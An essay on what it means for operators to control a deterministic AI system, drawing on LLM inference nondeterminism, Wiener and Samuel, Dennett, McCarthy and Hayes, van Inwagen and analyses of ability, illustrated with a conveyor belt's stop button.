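# What it means for operators to control a deterministic AI system

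## Fixed outputs and the question of control

A deterministic system gives the same output whenever its inputs and settings are the same. A pocket calculator is deterministic, and so, under the right conditions, is a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. An operator is a person or team who can set some of a system's inputs or settings while it is in use. Some people have concluded from determinism that operators control everything the system does, while others have concluded that nobody controls anything.

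### Inputs, settings and outputs

In symbols, a deterministic system is a function y = f(x, s). Here x stands for the inputs, which the system receives during a run, and s for the settings, which someone fixes before the run. Each pair (x, s) has exactly one output y. For a language model the two lists look roughly like this:

- **Inputs:** the user's instruction, the conversation so far, documents that a search brings in, results that tools return, sensor readings.
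- **Settings:** the weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator writes beforehand), the temperature (how far the program may stray from the likeliest next token), the random seed, and the software and hardware that do the arithmetic.

Language models usually pick each token by a weighted draw, but the draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, which is a fixed procedure that starts from the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the output as a sample from a probability distribution before the generator's state is fixed, and as a function of that state, the weights, the input text, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment once all of these are fixed.

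At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, which should make its output repeatable. Yet Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still give varying answers at this setting. According to a passage from that work quoted in Willison (2025), the main cause is server load. Servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. A different batch size changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding then gives slightly different results. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that outputs repeated token for token when requests were sent one at a time with the cache of earlier computations switched off.

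So f had an input that was missing from the list, namely the other requests in the batch. Operators can remove its influence, at a price. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models, in which a request can carry its own seed even above temperature zero. The average slowdown was 34.35%, against the 61.5% that Thinking Machines had reported for its own version. (According to *Same Request, Different Answer*, those benchmarks ran with the cache disabled, so the figure leaves out whatever the cache would have changed.)

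The list of inputs and settings grows again for an agent, a system in which a model calls tools and acts on the results. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute. Its behaviour depends on the order database, the clock and the support queue, and fixing the seed does not keep a database row or a webpage unchanged. A system is therefore deterministic only relative to the complete list, and the operator typically sets only a few items on it.

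### What came out and what went in

Suppose, though, that the list is complete and the same (x, s) really does always give the same y. One line of thought then runs: people built f, people chose s, people supply much of x, so the output is theirs and they control it. The opposite line starts from the same facts and adds that the operator is part of the physical world too. If earlier events settled which button the operator would press, as well as what the machine would do next, then nobody steers anything and events merely unroll. (Philosophers have long argued over whether determinism leaves anyone able to do other than they do.)

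The classic dispute over whether people control whatever they have put into a machine took place between Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel in the journal *Science* in 1960. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Samuel worked at IBM and had written a checkers program that improved with experience.

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may fail to control a machine they built because it acts much faster than they do. He compared the operator to a driver who reacts to the wall only after the car has hit it. He was disputing a popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore intervene at any time. He allowed that people can perhaps, in principle, understand the elements of any machine's behaviour sooner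 or later. But that understanding may arrive long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism can no longer prevent anything.

Wiener's second argument, besides speed, was that the steps themselves become hard to follow, and his example was checkers. A simple program scores each legal move by a weighted sum of considerations, such as pieces gained and mobility, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time, reviews the record of past games, and works out which weights would have best fitted the won games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could clearly outplay the person who programmed it. The procedure doesn't need chance or a will of its own, yet the programmer who wrote every rule may have no idea what weights the rules will produce. Wiener concluded that with this technique, the designer and operator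 lose an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

Wiener also pointed out that people act by feedback, adjusting as they see how things are going. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but without a sense of where their limbs are, they cannot stand up. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not know when to use it. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner can stop it at any time but goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

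Samuel replied to Wiener that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the sentence with the words "Wiener, to the contrary" in the middle. Samuel argued that the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He held to this view. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), commenting on an earlier Wiener paper, judged Wiener's later fears largely unjustified and complained of people who blame the computer for human failings.

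Samuel's claim is about where outputs come from, so one can accept it, malfunctions aside, without weakening Wiener's case. It does not follow that the people who put something in knew what it would lead to, that the operators had any part in writing the program, or that anyone can step in before the output takes effect. The problem lies in Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions, because a machine can derive in a second what its programmer would need a month to retrace. Samuel's own checkers program is an awkward case, because a programmer who loses to it did put in everything that won the game. Wiener discussed the program a few years later in *God and Golem, Inc*, when he asked whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature, and lose. The 1981 comments describe computers as a million times faster than the brain, which if anything supports Wiener.

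Samuel also tried to rule out the idea that nobody controls anything. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and human action is as mechanical as the machine's. This makes the operator's control depend on people not being mechanical, and a better account of control would hold even if they are.

### Control, causation and prediction

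The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) holds in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* that causation and control are different things, and that a person's power of self-control does not depend on whether determinism is true. Someone who fires a cannonball causes it to land where it does but has no control over it after it leaves the barrel, while a drone pilot keeps control throughout the flight. For Dennett, the pilot's control depends on feedback loops that give current information about what each push of the joystick has done, the kind of information that Wiener's ataxia patient lacked.

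To paraphrase Dennett, A controls B if A can bring B into whichever state A wants, out of the states B is normally capable of. This definition has three parts, and some can hold without the others.

An operator can control a system only if the system could be in more than one state. Those states need only be ones the system would normally have. A train driver controls the train's speed, and being unable to steer left does not count against that control, because trains do not normally steer.

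Control requires a controller that wants a particular outcome. Gravity determines where a dropped cup ends up, but it doesn't control the cup, because it has no desire for the cup to be on the floor. Engineers' definitions of control often include this element. *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* (Winning) quotes one that refers to a "desired response". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites another, in which the aim is to make some output behave in a desired way by manipulating some input. The paper's own definition puts even more weight on wanting, since it defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

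Last, A must have the power to put B into "whichever" state A wants, so it is not enough that B is already in the state A wants. A passenger may want the train to go exactly 100 kilometres an hour, and it may be doing so, but the passenger does not control it. The driver's control consists partly in what would happen if the driver wanted 60 instead. Dennett's "can" covers all the states the driver does not currently want, but the definition does not explain what makes it true that the driver can bring them about.

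With the parts laid out, control is easier to keep separate from three of its neighbours.

Causing an outcome is broader than controlling it. Winning discusses the cyberneticist Donald MacKay's proposal for distinguishing control from ordinary production, on which a controlling input determines the form of the output without supplying all of its energy. The driver of a running car steers while the engine supplies the energy to move it, whereas people pushing a stalled car supply that energy themselves. But a spark that burns down a warehouse also releases far more energy than it supplies, and nobody would call it a controller. As Winning notes, control also requires a systematic relation between the condition that sets off the control process and the effect that follows.

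Determination, the relation in y = f(x, s), differs from control because it doesn't require anyone to want a particular output. Some of the factors that determine an outcome are also the wrong ones for controlling it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that a person's intention to raise an arm can serve as a "control variable" for the movement, while highly specific neural states are too fine-grained to do so. Without the intention, the arm would stay down, and with it, the arm would also go up in other similar circumstances. Similarly, billions of weights help determine the length of a language model's answer, but an operator who wants shorter answers edits a line of the system prompt.

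Prediction comes apart from control in both directions. Chin and colleagues exclude from their definition any goal that is a foregone conclusion, and their example is the sunrise, which people can rely on completely and do not control. Going the other way, a driver on a gusty road cannot say what the wheel's position will be in ten seconds, and keeps the car in its lane anyway by correcting as the gusts come. (Whether anyone can in fact predict a given deterministic system is a further matter.)

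The claims that operators control everything and that nobody controls anything both seem mistaken. Determining an output isn't enough to control it, because control also depends on what the operators want and whether they have the power to get it. But some deterministic systems can be controlled and others can't, and the difference matters a great deal in practice. A car with working steering and a car with a snapped steering column are equally deterministic, but every driver cares which one they are driving. Chin and colleagues make a related reply to theorists who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never control it. They argue that without the concept of control, we lose the vocabulary for distinguishing cases where someone can steer from cases where they cannot. That seems right, and it applies to machines at least as well as to societies.

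### A conveyor belt with a stop button

Definitions of control are hard to test on a language model because nobody can write out its full function. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of just twenty tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. The definitions can be checked by hand on a smaller system, such as a conveyor belt with a computer-run stop button.

The belt stops exactly when the operator presses stop and at least one of three further things holds: the setting is strict, the load is normal, or someone types the code 7391. In symbols:

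stop = press AND (strict OR normal load OR code 7391)

| Item | Kind | Possible values | How it comes to have its value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop button | Input | Pressed, not pressed | The operator chooses, at any moment |
| Load | Input | Normal, high | Depends on the day; high on 10% of days |
| Code | Input | None, or one of 10,000 four-digit codes | The operator can type any code, but does not know which one works |
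| Mode | Setting | Standard, strict | Currently standard; operators can change it only overnight |

The inputs and setting can combine in 2 × 2 × 10,001 × 2 = 80,008 ways, counting "no code" as a possible entry, and the rule gives one output for each. The belt stops in 30,004 of them. Pressing stop works in strict mode at any load and in standard mode at normal load, whatever the operator types. In standard mode at high load, it works with exactly one of the 10,001 possible entries. If nobody presses the button, the belt keeps running.

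The belt's log covers 1,000 days in standard mode. During that time, operators pressed stop 40 times, always at normal load. Nobody typed a code, and the belt stopped every time.

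## Ability defined by intervention

Dennett's definition of control leaves the word "can" unexplained. A train driver doing 100 kilometres an hour can do 60 instead. If the driver and train are both deterministic, something other than what they are about to do must make this true. The computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, needed an exact sense of "can" because they wanted a program that decides what to do by comparing the results of the different actions it can take. That sense had to give the program alternatives without denying that it is a deterministic machine.

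### Cutting the output lines

McCarthy and Hayes represent the world as a system of finite automata, machines with a limited number of possible states, joined by lines that carry signals. One automaton might be a person and another the room. Time moves in whole steps, and there are two kinds of equation:

- **State:** aᵢ(t+1) = Aᵢ(aᵢ(t), signals arriving at time t)
- **Signal:** sⱼ(t) = Sⱼ(aᵢ(t)), where i is the automaton that sends signal j

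An automaton's next state depends on its present state and the signals it receives, while the signals it sends depend only on its present state. Given the initial states and any outside inputs, the equations allow exactly one future.

To work out what an automaton p can do, McCarthy and Hayes build a second system, Sₚ, by replacing p's output lines with free inputs and leaving the rest unchanged. The statement can(p, π, s), read as "p can bring about condition π in situation s", is true if some sequence of signals on those inputs would eventually put Sₚ into a state where π holds.

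Their worked example has three automata, all starting in state 0. The third never leaves that state and only ever sends the signal 0, so the first two do all the work. With the third left out, the equations are:

- a₁(t+1) = a₁(t) + s₂(t), where s₂(t) is always 1
- a₂(t+1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t)
- s₁(t) = 2 if a₁(t) = 0, and 1 otherwise

Can automaton 1 put automaton 2 into state 1?

| Time | a₁ | s₁, line intact | a₂, line intact | s₁, line cut | a₂, line cut |
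| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With the line intact, automaton 2 jumps from 0 to 2, and because it never goes down again, it will never be in state 1. If the line is cut, a signal of 1 at time 0 puts automaton 2 in state 1. This is an ordinary signal, which automaton 1 sends at every later step. McCarthy (2000), revising this part of the earlier paper, writes that automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1 "but won't".

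The third automaton, by contrast, cannot put automaton 2 in state 1, although its signal, doubled, also feeds into automaton 2. If McCarthy and Hayes cut the third automaton's line, automaton 1 still follows its own equation and sends a 2 at time 0, so automaton 2 skips past state 1 whatever signal arrives on the cut line.

"Will never" and "can" are both true here because they concern different systems. What will happen depends on all the equations, including the one that produces p's signals, while what p can do depends on all of them except that one. An automaton with a quite different program, wired into the same place, would therefore have exactly the same abilities. McCarthy and Hayes concede that this is somewhat counter-intuitive, but they have a good reason for it. A program that is still deciding has not yet computed what it will do, so it makes sense for it to treat any result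 that some sequence of its outputs would achieve as possible. McCarthy adds that East Germany deprived its citizens of choices in this sense, though not of any freedom that quantum mechanics or chaos theory might supply.

### Operators at the console

In the conveyor belt example, the operator is one automaton and the belt's computer is another. Two lines run from the operator to the computer, one from the button and one from the keypad. Suppose the mode is standard and the load is high. Cutting both lines leaves 2 × 10,001 = 20,002 combinations of signals, and exactly one of them, "stop, 7391", stops the belt. By McCarthy and Hayes's definition, that one combination is enough for operators to be able to stop the belt at high load, even though the log contains no such stop and they don't know the code.

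The load is an outside input, and McCarthy and Hayes offer two variants of "can" for systems with such inputs. In cana, a single sequence of outputs must achieve the goal for any outside inputs. Operators can stop the belt in this sense, since "stop, 7391" works at any load. In canb, the outputs may depend on what p receives, so p can achieve a goal if some automaton in p's place would achieve it for any outside inputs.

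The two variants differ if the operators want a belt that runs on normal days and stops on busy ones. No fixed signal will do that. Leaving the button alone never stops the belt, "stop, 7391" always does, and pressing stop without the right code stops it only on normal days. But a controller that received a load reading could send "stop, 7391" on busy days only. So operators have this ability in the canb sense if a load reading reaches their desk, and lose it if somebody unplugs the display, even though the button and keypad have not changed. McCarthy and Hayes did not know which variant was preferable.

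The definition also applies to the belt's computer. If we cut the line from the computer to the motor and treat the computer's output as free, the computer can keep the belt running whatever the operators press or type. The operators can also stop the belt. Both claims can be true because each holds fixed what the other treats as free. The operators' ability depends on the computer continuing to follow its rule, since no signal from the console would guarantee a stop if the computer's output could be anything. That assumption is safe enough for a conveyor belt, but operators of a system whose developer may replace its weights overnight may lose an ability they had the day before.

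### The do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl later built a general theory of causation on much the same operation. In a structural causal model, each variable has an equation that gives its value from the values of its direct causes. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In this notation, can(p, π, s) is true when at least one intervention do(p's outputs = o₀, o₁, o₂, …), starting from s, leads to π.

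Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. In the belt's log, operators pressed stop only at normal load, and the belt stopped every time. Under do(press) on a randomly chosen day, in standard mode with no code, the belt would stop 90% of the time, because the load is high on the other 10% of days. The intervention removes the dependence of pressing on load, whatever its form, and the log alone doesn't show what happens without that dependence.

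McCarthy and Hayes interpret counterfactuals in the same way. To evaluate "if I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit", they take yesterday's state, break the connection where the nerves leave the speaker's head, send the signals for striking the match, and follow the equations. Whether the match lights then depends on conditions such as whether it was wet. They thought a program could learn from its mistakes by accepting such counterfactuals.

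The do-operator doesn't by itself define ability, because it can be applied to any variable. The intervention do(load = normal) is well defined, and under it the stop button works without a code, but no operator can lower the load just by choosing to. Likewise, do(H = 0), where H = 0 is a request to shut down, can describe a request that no operator would make. The notation gives the consequences of a change, but a claim about what operators can do also needs a list of the variables they can set.

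### The consequence argument

Some philosophers would reply that none of this is really ability. The best-known argument on their side comes from van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*. A judge need only raise his hand at time T to spare a criminal from execution. He deliberates calmly, under no pressure and with nothing holding his arm down, and doesn't raise it. Let P₀ be the complete state of the world at some moment before the judge's birth, L all the laws of physics together, and P the complete state of the world at T. To "render a proposition false" is to produce conditions sufficient for its being false. The argument then runs:

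1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at T, P would be false.
3. If step 2 is true, then if the judge could have raised his hand, he could have rendered P false.
4. If he could have rendered P false, and P₀ and L together entail it, he could have rendered "P₀ and L" false.
5. If he could have rendered "P₀ and L" false, he could have rendered L false.
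6. He could not have rendered L false.
7. So if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand.

McCarthy and Hayes wrote before van Inwagen, but their definition implies that they should object to step 6 of his argument. Suppose the judge is an automaton, and we cut the nerves to his arm and send the signal that raises it. The distant past and the equations for the rest of the world stay the same. Only the equation linking the judge's state to his nerve signals no longer holds, and that equation was part of L. So there is something the judge can do such that, if he did it, L would be false. If that is all "could have rendered L false" means, then step 6 is mistaken.

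This makes it sound as though the judge can break the laws of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* sets out a reply by the philosopher David Lewis, who distinguished two abilities. The first is the ability to do something such that, had I done it, the laws would have been different. The second is the ability to do something that would have caused the laws to be different. Only the second is incredible, and compatibilists (who think that determinism leaves people able to do otherwise) need only the first. McCarthy and Hayes's cut fits this well, because the departure from L happens at the cut, causally before the hand is raised, and raising the hand doesn't itself violate L.

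On the causal reading, step 6 is true and the problem is in step 5 instead. Van Inwagen supports step 5 with the conjunction "the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588, and Peter van Inwagen never visits Alaska". If he can render this false, he can render the part about Alaska false. That is right, but a trip to Alaska falsifies the second half by itself. A raised hand conflicts with the laws of physics, L, only when P₀ is added, since many lawful histories include raised hands.

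Incompatibilists have several answers. Van Inwagen anticipated objections that rest on an analysis of "can", such as the view that someone could have done a thing if they would have done it had they chosen to. He argued that if an analysis makes one of his premises false, that counts against the analysis, because he had defended each premise without assuming any account of "can". To support step 6, he imagined a physicist who could build an accelerator that sends protons at twice the speed of light. "Nothing travels faster than light" would then not be a law, even if nobody ever built the accelerator. This is persuasive about the physicist, but the physicist's experiment would itself violate the supposed law, and the judge raising a hand would not. The example therefore supports step 6 only on the causal reading.

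A simpler an­swer seems stronger.

One argument for incompatibilism assumes that people are able to do only what would require no difference in the past or the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this is a natural way to understand the limits on our powers, and that it leads more or less directly to incompatibilism. Those who define ability by intervention reject this assumption.

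Van Inwagen restated the argument in 1983 with an operator N, where Np means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. His rule Beta lets us infer Nq from Np and N(if p then q). Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Beta has a false consequence. Suppose nobody tossed a certain fair coin, though somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, or about its not landing tails, because nobody can choose how a fair coin lands. But somebody had a choice about its landing neither way, since they could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted that Beta was invalid and redefined Np to mean that p is true and nobody can do anything such that p might be false if they did it. The new definition avoids the coin counterexample but won't persuade anyone who accepts the cut, because they will deny that N, so defined, applies to the laws.

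The outcome of this debate matters little to operators. An incompatibilist can accept the cut as a description of what a console allows and still deny that it captures the sense of "can" that matters when we blame the judge.

### Where to make the cut

A more practical difficulty is that the answer depends on which line is cut. McCarthy and Hayes show this with a person. Cutting at the joints gives sensible answers about whether he can fit through a hole, but it also implies that he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. Cutting further in, where nerve signals reach the muscles, takes the muscles' limits into account, so he can no longer jump over buildings. But he can still ride a unicycle, because the right nerve signals would do it. Further in again, they imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the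 brain, which holds all the person's knowledge. With the cut there, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he does not know it.

The belt gives the same spread of answers. Suppose it is a busy day in standard mode:

| Where the cut falls | What becomes free | Can operators stop the belt? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settings file | The mode, along with the button and keypad | Yes, with strict mode and stop, and no code |
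| Console | The button and keypad | Yes, with "stop, 7391" |
| Hand | Nerve signals to the arm and fingers | Yes, if the operator can reach the keypad |
| Decision | Intentions such as "stop the belt" | No, because carrying it out takes a code the operator does not know |

The answer for the settings file does not account for the fact that operators can change the mode only overnight. A fairer version lets that line vary only at night, and by that version operators can stop the belt tomorrow. The answer for the decision depends on which intention is meant, since an operator who for some reason intended to type 7391 would succeed.

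If operators' ability is defined by what they could get by changing a language model's weights, they count as having abilities as implausible as jumping over a building. For almost anything a model of that size could do, some set of weights would make it do it, so operators with permission to overwrite the weights file "can" get any of those behaviors. Nobody would call this control, because nobody could find the right weights.

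McCarthy and Hayes point out that one could keep narrowing the notion of "can" until people can do only what they actually do, which would make the word superfluous. They advise against looking for a single best notion, since each is useful somewhere. That seems right, but it leaves a claim such as "operators can shut the system down" incomplete until somebody specifies what is allowed to vary and what is held fixed.

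The verdict also depends on how one divides the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees a group of people. The other groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. The first Martian can argue that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and that when the meeting ends, the heads will stop interacting with each other but not with their bodies. McCarthy and Hayes add that few automata can be split into two parts with only a few signals passing between them, so one that can is very unlikely to split that way in a second place. They conclude that our usual division into people and things has an objective, preferred status. Their argument clearly separates an operator from the system if the operator only presses a button twice a month, but less clearly if the operator spends all day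 reading summaries the system wrote and approving steps it proposed.

### Systems that control their own actions

Some AI systems look more like agents than a conveyor belt does. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List gives three conditions for free will. The system must act on goals and beliefs, have alternative possibilities, and have causal control, meaning that its actions systematically co-vary with its goals and beliefs.

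List argues that deterministic code does not rule out alternative possibilities, because the same system can be described at different levels. The complete state of a computer's logic gates allows only one next action, but many gate states can correspond to the same beliefs and goals, and they may lead to different actions. So if we hold only the beliefs and goals fixed, more than one action is possible. McCarthy gives a similar example, in which superhuman Martians compute a chess program's move from its electronics, while a human player can only narrow it down to two. McCarthy treats the human's model as a nondeterministic approximation to the program, whereas List thinks the system has real choices at the higher level, provided that the best explanation of the system treats it as an agent. McCarthy allows chess programs a little free will because they consider alternatives, but List allows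 them none because a purely mechanical description explains them just as well, as it would the belt.

Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, objects that List's framework assumes what it is meant to show. In List's earlier formal work, the futures open to an agent depend only on the past described at the level of agents. Birch does not assume this, and adds a bridging principle that a future is open to an agent only if it is also physically possible. A version of van Inwagen's argument then works. The early state of the universe, the laws, and the mapping from physical facts to facts about agents together entail the action. All three are the same in every future open to the agent, so the action is too. Birch acknowledges that a compatibilist can reject the bridging principle. But List's framework is then a way of stating compatibilism and gives no independent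 reason to believe it, which seems a fair criticism.

List's condition of causal control can be useful even to someone who isn't persuaded by his account of free will. But it raises a worry about whether operators can still control a system if its own goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does.

Operators can control a system even when its own goals and beliefs cause its actions, because causes come in chains. If operators can change the system's goals or beliefs, and its actions co-vary with those, then operators can change its actions. Causal control in List's sense therefore helps operators, since it lets them influence actions through goals and beliefs. List notes that giving people information and motivation usually changes their behaviour more effectively than acting on their brains directly. Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor have developed a logic of social influence in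 which one agent gets another to act by influencing its choice, though the influenced agent still chooses. To test for this kind of control in McCarthy and Hayes's terms, we cut the operator's output lines, keep all of the system's equations, including those that lead from its goals to its actions, and ask whether some signal on those lines would produce the action.

But List's condition covers only the link from goals and beliefs to actions, and operators also need a link from themselves to the goals and beliefs. For example, one purchasing agent might take its goal each morning from the system prompt, while another has a goal from training that no prompt will change. Their actions co-vary equally well with their goals, so both have causal control, but operators can steer only the first by giving it a goal. They might still steer the second through its beliefs, by choosing what it reads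 or by lying to it. In the belt example, anyone who could feed the computer a false load reading could stop the belt without a code. This is a fragile kind of control, because it fails as soon as the system starts checking the information it receives.

The extreme case is a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A goddess, Diana, knows the deterministic laws and the complete state of the universe. She creates a zygote so that it will grow into Ernie, a rational, self-controlled adult who thirty years later will judge a certain action best and do it. Some philosophers say Ernie does not act freely, and infer that nobody does in a deterministic world. Others start from an atom-for-atom duplicate of Ernie with an ordinary origin, who seems as free as anyone, and infer that Ernie is free too.

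Whatever the answer, Ernie's action depends on his own judgment, and Diana brought it about. If we intervene on what she does at the moment of creation, she can get the action she wants, or a different one by making a different zygote. If we intervene on what she does twenty-nine years later, she can't change the action unless she has kept some way to influence Ernie. Developers who train a model and then publish its weights are in something like Diana's position, but without her foreknowledge.

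## Trying, succeeding and knowing how

McCarthy and Hayes's definition implies that operators can stop the conveyor belt on a busy day, even though doing so requires a code that none of them knows. An older definition seems more likely to avoid this result because it makes ability depend on what would happen if the person tried. An operator who tried to stop the belt would type the right code, 7391, only by luck.

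### The conditional analysis

David Hume gave an early version in 1748, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* quotes. Liberty, for Hume, is a power of acting or not acting according to what we will: "if we choose to move, we also may". Everyone has it who is not a prisoner in chains. In 1912 G. E. Moore turned the idea into a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had something been different. A person could have acted otherwise, on Moore's view, if they would have done so had they chosen to. Later versions mostly replace choosing with trying:

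S can φ if and only if S would φ if S tried to φ.

According to the conditional analysis of ability, a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Applied to operators, this means that they can stop a system if and only if it would stop if they tried to stop it.

Philosophers usually follow Robert Stalnaker in checking such a conditional. They consider the situation where S tries but as little else as possible differs from the actual one, and ask whether S succeeds. If S does try, that situation is the actual one. Determinism doesn't prevent such a conditional from being true. Even if earlier events settled that an operator would leave the button alone, it can still be true that the belt would have stopped if they had tried to stop it.

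In standard mode at normal load, an operator who tries to stop the belt presses the button, and the belt stops. At high load, the same operator presses the button and perhaps adds a guessed code, but the belt almost certainly keeps running. Unlike McCarthy and Hayes's cut, the conditional analysis changes only whether the operator tries, and leaves the operator's own mind to produce the signals. So what operators know affects what they can do, although the definition doesn't mention knowledge.

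This is an attractive definition, and nearly everyone who has worked on it agrees that it fails as it stands.

### Where trying and ability come apart

The best-known counterexample comes from Keith Lehrer. He imagines being offered a bowl of red sugar balls when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, since there is nothing wrong with his hands, but he cannot take one because he cannot bring himself to choose it. Roderick Chisholm made the same objection, that the conditional can be true even if the person is unable to try.

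Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, prefers to make the point with coma patients and brainwashed members of a cult, because it is less clear that a phobia stops people from forming the intention. An operator's version is easy to construct. Suppose fumes have knocked out the only person on the night shift. The most similar situation in which this person tries to press stop is one in which they are awake, and in that situation the belt stops. On the conditional analysis, then, an unconscious operator can stop the belt. (Less dramatic things also keep people from trying, and the system itself may be one of them.)

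The obvious fix is to add that the person must be able to try, but that is another ability that needs its own analysis. Moore suggested that people can choose something if they would choose it, had they chosen to make that choice. Jaster objects that this is either circular or the start of a regress. Christopher Peacocke proposed instead that the person's trying must be a "close" possibility, roughly one that we cannot rely on not happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a person whose passing mood makes them averse to red candy. They could easily have been in a different mood, but they still can't take the candy now. Similarly, an operator who nods off for a minute could easily have been awake, but cannot stop anything during that minute.

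Sometimes trying leads to the wrong action. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, describe an elevator with two buttons wired the wrong way round, so that the basement button leads to the ground floor and the ground-floor button to the basement. John, unaware of this, will end up on the wrong floor whichever he tries to reach. The conditional analysis implies that he can reach neither, though each is one button press away. It even implies that he cannot avoid going to the basement and cannot avoid going to the ground floor, which is absurd. On a console with the "start" and "stop" labels swapped, it would likewise imply that operators cannot stop the belt, even though pressing the button labelled "start" would stop it.

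A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way when a certain thing happens, such as sugar's tendency to dissolve when put in water. A **fink** is something that removes a disposition when the test for it begins. Jaster's example is a fuse. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, but if the line has a fuse, the touch makes the wire go dead.

Suppose the belt's stop button sits under a hinged cover, and opening the cover makes the controller reload its software, which leaves the stop circuit dead for thirty seconds. While the cover is closed the circuit is live, and an engineer who measured it would find nothing wrong. But anyone who wants to press the button has to open the cover first, so the circuit is dead when they press it. This is a counterexample to a conditional definition of the circuit's disposition, because the disposition was there until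 someone tested it. The conditional still seems to me the right test of what operators can do in the next thirty seconds, since no attempt with that button would work.

A circuit can also work the other way, staying dead until opening the cover switches it on. An inspector who measured it while it was idle would report a fault, even though every attempt would succeed. With finks, operators should care about what happens when they try rather than the state of the idle circuit.

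Trying can also stop people from doing something they are able to do. Mandelkern and colleagues give the example of David, who can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but not if he tries to, because he would then concentrate on his breathing. Similarly, an operator might keep the belt's speed even by feel but overcorrect whenever they think about it. The conditional analysis wrongly implies that David and the operator lack these abilities.

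A **mask** leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. A vase in bubble wrap is still fragile, but it won't break if someone drops it. In standard mode, high load masks the belt's stop button. The button, wiring and program are unchanged, but pressing stop does nothing.

Bruce Aune suggested adding "and nothing interferes" to the conditional, but it is hard to say what counts as interference. Michael Fara pointed out that you can keep a kazoo from buzzing by stuffing it with paper, waxing the reed, covering the end or dipping it in honey, and that any finite list would leave something out. If "nothing interferes" just means that nothing prevents success, the definition becomes trivial. Operators would then count as able to stop the belt with a button painted on the wall, because pressing it would stop the belt if nothing, including the lack of wires, prevented that.

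### General ability and ability on this occasion

A more promising approach separates two things people mean by "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a trained tennis player standing at the service line, ball and racquet in hand, with an equally trained player who has no racquet and is miles from a court. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the player on the court has the specific ability to serve on this occasion.

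Mandelkern and colleagues hold that a person has a general ability to do something when they have the specific ability to do it in a suitable proportion of normal situations. They argue that, given this distinction, masks and finks are no longer counterexamples. If someone's vase is in bubble wrap that they cannot remove, they cannot break it now by dropping it, as the conditional implies, but they still have the general ability to break it. Likewise, operators who press stop without the code on a busy day in standard mode cannot stop the belt then, but they keep their general ability to stop it.

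The suitable proportion depends on the context and can be low. "Rats carry bubonic plague" may be true although few rats do, and we say that the basketball player Stephen Curry can make a difficult kind of shot even if he misses half the time. The general claim is therefore a poor guide to emergencies. "Operators can stop the belt" is true in the general sense if pressing stop works on 90% of days, even if the other 10% are the only days on which anyone urgently needs to stop it.

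Jaster thinks of the difference as a matter of degree. On Jaster's own account, the success view, S has the ability to φ if S does φ in a sufficient share of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to. Which situations are relevant depends on which facts we hold fixed, and the more facts about the present occasion we hold fixed, the more specific the ability. For an operator who presses stop and types nothing, the shares are:

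| Facts held fixed | Share of attempts that stop the belt |
| --- | --- |
| Standard mode | 90% |
| Standard mode, normal load | 100% |
| Standard mode, high load | 0% |
| Strict mode | 100% |

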